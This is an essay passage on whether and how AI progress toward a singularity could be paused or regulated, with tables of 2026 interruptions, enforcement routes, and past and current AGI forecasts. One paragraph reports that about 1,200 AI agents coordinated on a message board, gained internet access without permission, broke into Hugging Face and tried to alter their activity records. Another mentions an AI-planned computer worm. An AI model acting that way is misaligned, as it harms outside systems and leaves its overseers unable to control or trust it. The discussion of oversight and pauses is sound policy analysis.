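| Nuclear power, since the 1970s | The United States regulated it heavily | Companies almost stopped building new plants |
| Human cloning, since the 1990s | Many countries banned it | Nobody is known to have cloned a person |

They attribute the successes to how little people gave up. Countries without nuclear power can burn coal or gas, and cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage. They expect restraint to fail when a technology has no substitute and quickly brings a large economic or military advantage. Their main example is nuclear weapons.

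But nuclear weapons are also evidence that restraint can slow a decisive technology. Eighty years after the first bomb, only nine countries have them, and South Africa dismantled the ones it built. Making a bomb requires rare material and large industrial plants, which are hard to hide. This is encouraging for controlling AI through its hardware, but less so for preventing a singularity altogether, because a single country or group that didn't hold back could be enough to cause one.

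Scientists can also agree to a pause themselves. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Most research resumed under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The pause worked partly because few laboratories could do the experiments and the scientists expected to be allowed to resume them.

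Drago proposes another kind of restraint, developing a better alternative first. Governments subsidised renewable energy long before it could compete with coal, and it is now often cheaper. He wants developers to do the same for AI that helps people with their work instead of replacing them. This could reduce the pressure to automate ordinary jobs. But a company trying to win a race in AI research would choose human researchers with AI assistants only if they were more productive than AI researchers working alone, and that advantage seems unlikely to last.

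### Who would have to agree?

Few organisations could train a leading AI model, and they depend on even fewer suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's leading AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the main supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. A few governments could therefore cut off a developer's supply of new chips, but they could not remove the chips it already had.

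Some campaigners want governments to ban the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed an open letter calling for such a ban from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of technology.

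In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down later, not an immediate pause. According to The Decoder, the signatories disagree among themselves. In *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes the difficulty as a giant collective action problem, in which everyone might gain from cooperation that nobody can achieve alone.

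Others want the companies to act without waiting for governments. In September, a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) called on them to negotiate a joint framework for the pace of development, with outsiders checking that they keep to it. Its signatories expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. That same month, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had a shared set of safety standards.

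By November, some experts thought preparing for a later slowdown was no longer enough. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, called for a pause until both security and methods for keeping AI under control are much better.

### What happened in 2026

Companies and governments did interrupt AI development several times in 2026:

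| Interruption | Duration | What stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US order against two Anthropic models | 12 June to 1 July | Customers' access to the models |
| OpenAI's first pause | Two weeks from 18 August | Some reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the October release | One model, which GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |

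The order against Anthropic is the clearest evidence that a government can act quickly. The Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare explains in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But withdrawing a finished model does not stop a company from developing the next one. Anthropic estimates that AI's share of its research grew sharply between March and August, a period that includes the withdrawal.

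OpenAI's first pause followed a serious loss of control. Chan and colleagues report that about 1,200 of the company's AI agents were supposed to complete computer security tests separately. Instead, they set up a message board, gained access to the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also attributed the pause to early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety rules.

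The second pause came after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains its leading models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in tests of whether it behaved as intended.

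A leading company can therefore slow down without waiting for its rivals, at least briefly, which Vinge's argument would not lead us to expect. But the two pauses lasted only about 25 days in total. At the recent growth rate reported by Epoch AI, effective computation rises by about 18 percent in that time, so even a complete stop would not have put OpenAI far behind. OpenAI also resumed training both times. We can infer little from these pauses about what a company would do if stopping for two years meant losing its lead for good.

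A pause can also delay the singularity by less time than the pause lasts. If governments stopped large training runs for two years while algorithms kept tripling in efficiency every year, developers could get nine times as much out of the same chips when training resumed. To avoid this, a pause would have to cover research on algorithms as well as training.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could make a later slowdown easier to check, but neither commitment limits how fast the companies may develop AI.

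### Rules for automated research

Chan and colleagues propose policies aimed directly at an intelligence explosion. They start with ways to keep outsiders informed, because a company could automate most of its research before anyone outside noticed. Governments could require companies to report on this automation and could place independent inspectors inside them, as they already do at nuclear power stations and large banks.

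They also want policymakers to consider ways of slowing automated research down:

- making further development depend on adequate safety measures
- limiting how much AI abilities may increase within a given period
- preparing ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres
- requiring some automated research to run on networks with no outside connection
- developing tools to check whether companies and countries keep their agreements.

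Governments would have to prepare all this in advance, since an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal lawmaking. But a government could abuse the same powers, for example by slowing every company except the one it favoured. Countries might also threaten or attack a rival that seemed close to an intelligence explosion, so Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share information about incidents and warning signs.

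OpenAI has proposed a similar condition for itself. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. Its eventual goal is safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The company admits that it can't yet make these as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power.

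The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks that a fully automated loop, in which AI improves AI without people, is a better target for regulation than the amount of computation used in training. Such a rule would leave most AI development alone and keep people involved where it matters most. But it would be harder to enforce from outside than a limit on computation, because outsiders can easily see a large data centre but can't tell whether people or programs are doing the research there.

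American rules alone would also leave developers in other countries free to continue, as the cadets at West Point expected. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of ability appears within a jurisdiction, so it doesn't cover AI developed abroad.

### How the route affects enforcement

A ban is easiest to enforce on routes that need large and unusual equipment.

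| Route | What inspectors could look for | What could defeat them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine learning | Very large clusters of AI chips | Better algorithms and models that anyone can download |
| Evolution from simple nervous systems | More computing power than the world has | A way to evolve intelligence with far less computation |
| Brain emulation | Thousands of microscopes and a large computer | Stolen copies of a finished scan |
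| Hand-written programs | Almost nothing | One group's discovery |
| Enhancement of human brains | Clinics and implants | Ordinary computers and networks |

The largest machine learning training runs are currently fairly easy to detect because they need so many chips and so much electricity. If the largest runs of 2026 take about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, finishing one in three months requires around 130,000 chips, assuming that each performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and works at 40 percent of its capacity. If each chip draws a kilowatt, together they use as much electricity as roughly 100,000 American homes.

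More efficient algorithms would make this much harder. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, the same result will take about 530 chips after five years, which would fit in one room. Inspectors would have to cut their limit on computation to a third each year to keep blocking the same level of ability. A ban on research would slow these gains, but it could not erase methods already published.

More groups would also be able to break the ban. Suppose each capable group has a 1 percent chance of breaking it in any year, independently of the others. With five groups, the ban has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years, but with fifty the chance is below 1 percent. In practice the groups would influence one another, but a ban on something cheap would still need far more supervision than one on something that only five companies can afford.

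Some of this spread has already happened. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the best models with downloadable weights are about four months behind the best closed ones, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Clark describes a prototype computer worm that uses such a model to plan its attacks. The model can run on a single AI chip, including one in a machine the worm has taken over, and about 37 percent of the worm's attacks succeed from start to finish. The worm shows why controls on large data centres would not cover every kind of AI, though it is very far from a system that could design its own successor.

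A small secret project would still have a weaker feedback loop than a large company, because it would have fewer chips for experiments. But it could still have plenty of researchers. If OpenAI's computers could run AI equivalent to 20 million researchers, a cluster a thousandth of that size could run the equivalent of 20,000, more than the leading companies employ today.

Brain emulation would be very easy to police before the first success, because nobody could secretly run thousands of microscopes for years. After that it would be very hard, because a finished scan is only data, and anyone who stole a copy could skip scanning, the slowest step. Running the emulation at normal speed would still take 10,000 chips or more at first. Replaying evolution is beyond anyone's reach without an enormous shortcut, which would also make the project easier to hide.

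Vinge's favourite route may be the hardest to ban. He expected that people linked ever more closely with computers and networks could become superhuman without any AI project, and he noted that most of those involved did not see their work as a route to superhuman intelligence. A government would have to decide which improvements in ordinary software to forbid. But the human part of the system would limit how fast this route could advance, so a government that had stopped the other routes might have more time to respond.

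### Is slowing research the right aim?

In November 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith wrote in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety Smith heard in San Francisco was about whether recursive self-improvement was near, and whether to slow AI down to prevent an intelligence explosion. Smith had become increasingly sceptical that this was the right discussion to have.

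Events in 2026 give this doubt some support. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did serious harm without any runaway improvement. A policy that only prevented machines from designing their successors would not have stopped those agents, and a proof that returns to research are too low for a singularity would not have made them safer.

But speed can matter even if the feedback later fades. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. Faster research leaves less time to build such defences, whether or not it ends in a singularity. So a delay of a year or two could be valuable even if permanent prevention is hopeless or unnecessary.

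## When is it expected, and how have past dates fared?

People have predicted dates for machine intelligence since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed. As of late November 2026, the singularity had not happened. Human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results, as VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) points out.

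Chalmers listed several well-known forecasts in 2010 and added his own. Kurzweil's second date is 2045, when he expects computer intelligence to exceed that of all humanity a billion times over, according to Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Route or basis | Outcome so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 | Understanding the brain or human thought | Missed |
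| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Several routes, most needing better hardware | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity | By 2021 | Trends in computer hardware | Missed, and later withdrawn |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | By about 2029 | Brain emulation | Open |
| Kurzweil | Singularity | 2045 | Accelerating technology | Open |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Human-level AI | Surprised if before 2040, but over 50% before 2100 | Finding the right algorithms | Open, but 2040 now looks late |

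Good and Yudkowsky both predicted dates that were too early. Yudkowsky later marked his article as obsolete and no longer defended either the date or the argument from hardware. Good had said only that his date was more probable than not, so one miss doesn't show that his estimate was unreasonable.

Vinge's forecast is harder to score because it has two deadlines. The abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, which would have been by 2023. Vinge also gave fixed dates, the last of which is 2030, to avoid Platt's Law, the tendency to forecast that AI is always thirty years away. He was right that the software would involve many false starts and would probably come only after hardware had surpassed the brain.

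Kurzweil tied his 2029 date to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. That is a weaker standard than matching an average human across intellectual tasks, so a machine could pass the test by 2029 even if human-level AI arrives later.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. About a third of them put it 16 to 25 years away, regardless of when the forecaster was writing. Yudkowsky's date, Kurzweil's first date and the midpoint of Vinge's range were all 24 or 25 years away when chosen. One explanation is that such a forecast makes the forecaster's work seem important and can't be proved wrong during their current career.

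The data did not support a rival theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Their best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. It came from a spreadsheet error, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered and both of them accepted. They had apparently read a column about how people reached their predictions as a column about who was an expert, so Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, the groups differed:

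| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

We can't conclude from this which group to trust, because people who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. They may have been optimistic before they became experts.

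The error also doesn't affect the main theoretical reason for doubting such forecasts. Experts predict well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI has had that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala added that people can estimate how long a project will take if it needs only work and money, but not if it needs a new insight. One of their examples of such an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. AI systems helped to produce that proof in November 2026. Developers had made this possible mainly by building more capable general models, which takes a great deal of work and money. If the ideas still missing from AI can be found in the same way, trends in computing and spending will be a better guide to when human-level AI will arrive than they were in 2012.

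At least one forecaster has not pushed back his date. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*. That date was 17 years away, well within the suspicious range, yet he was still giving the same odds for the same year more than a decade later.

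### Recent forecasts have mostly been too slow

Since 2025, forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress. The table also includes a result about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, from the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which runs forecasting tournaments.

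| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | July 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
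| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. It was 28 years too late, since the event happened within two years of the survey. Todd did little better, giving the event a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

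Todd says he underestimated the pace of progress because of two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. A rise from 2 to 4 percent can be equivalent to a later rise from 10 to 20 percent, not from 10 to 12.

Cotra quickly found one of her own forecasts too conservative. In January 2026, when the best model could complete five-hour software tasks about half the time, she guessed that by the end of the year the best model would complete 24-hour tasks at the same rate. By early March, she reports in Planned Obsolescence, a new model had reached about 12 hours, though with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours.

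Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027, was also too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to 75 percent. At 65 percent, the rise to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

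Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. The underestimates mainly concern what AI can do on well-defined tasks, so they are weaker evidence about when it will replace people across the economy.

### What forecasters expect now

The forecasts of 2026 look inconsistent because people are forecasting different things. Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. His "full AGI" also covers exceptional achievements, such as developing new scientific theories. Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

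*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines two milestones that the AI Futures Project uses. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually every task.

Others ask about an intelligence explosion or its consequences. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, discuss the chance of an explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano considers a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Patel gives his own dates in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

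The slowest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked when more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
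| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Hassabis | AGI | Within two to three years |
| Patel | AI equal to the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
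| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | Explosion producing AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters | AGI, by the institute's definition | Median 2047 |
| Experts | AGI, by the institute's definition | Median 2050 |

Legg's figures come from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026), and Hassabis's from The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Christiano, Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

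The early dates are less independent than they look, because several people changed their minds after reading the same report, METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest single influence on their forecast. They take it to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 percent chance. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) concluded in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that models generally beat expert judgement. This model failed within three months, though the failure was easy to see because the model had given the result a probability.

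Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that anyone following what Anthropic and OpenAI had said about their own progress should have moved their dates months earlier.

Patel was also swayed by watching AI solve mathematical problems that had defeated experts for decades. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method works. A system that persistently tries combinations of known ideas could therefore achieve a great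 deal. His argument is plausible for improving today's methods, but weaker if human-level AI needs an idea that nobody would find by trying combinations.

The institute's panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment and most of the year's mathematical results, so its medians may already be out of date. The medians are also 21 and 24 years ahead, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala often found in forecasts. As Legg's forecast illustrates, being in that range does not show whether they are wrong.

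### Where the spread comes from

Much of the disagreement comes from how forecasters define the event. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which puts his date for full AGI in the early 2030s. The institute's definition also requires a product to be on sale and a majority of its panel to agree, both of which could happen well after the first capable system appears. Small differences in wording can matter even more. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers put "high-level machine intelligence" 69 years before "full automation of labour", although the two events sound similar.

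Erdil says most of the gap between him and Kokotajlo comes from how strong each expects the feedback to be. Kokotajlo thinks it much more likely than Erdil does that software alone could sustain the feedback.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI takes over all AI research at the end of 2028, and that full automation still requires twelve years of progress at the recent pace. Without acceleration, full automation would arrive at the end of 2040. Patel expects automated research to fit about six years of progress, as much as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, into a single year. At that speed, full automation would arrive at the end of 2030.

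Feedback affects the date of the first automated researcher much less than the date of superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues got July or September 2027 by extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement with no further acceleration. Their full model, which includes further acceleration and was adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Extending the speed-up that staff reported gave mid-2028. Someone who doubts runaway feedback could therefore accept an early date for automated research and still expect superintelligence decades later.

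Forecast dates also depend on the shape of the trend before automation. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) looked for alternatives to forecasting from the length of tasks AI can complete. People disagreed strongly about whether the trend in task length would accelerate, so the same data could lead to vastly different dates.

The route to machine intelligence explains almost none of the spread among the 2026 forecasts, because they all concern the continued development of today's trained systems. It mattered more in the older forecasts, since Kurzweil was relying on brain emulation and Yudkowsky on faster hardware. None of the forecasters in the 2026 table gives separate dates for trained, emulated and evolved intelligence. The 2026 memo on brain emulation comes closest. It predicts that trained AI will reach human level first and that a human emulation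 will follow about a year or more later, so its date for emulation depends on the date for trained AI. If the institute's medians are right instead, trained AI would arrive at around the time the Allen Institute expects human emulation, "a few decades" from now, and it would again be unclear which comes first.
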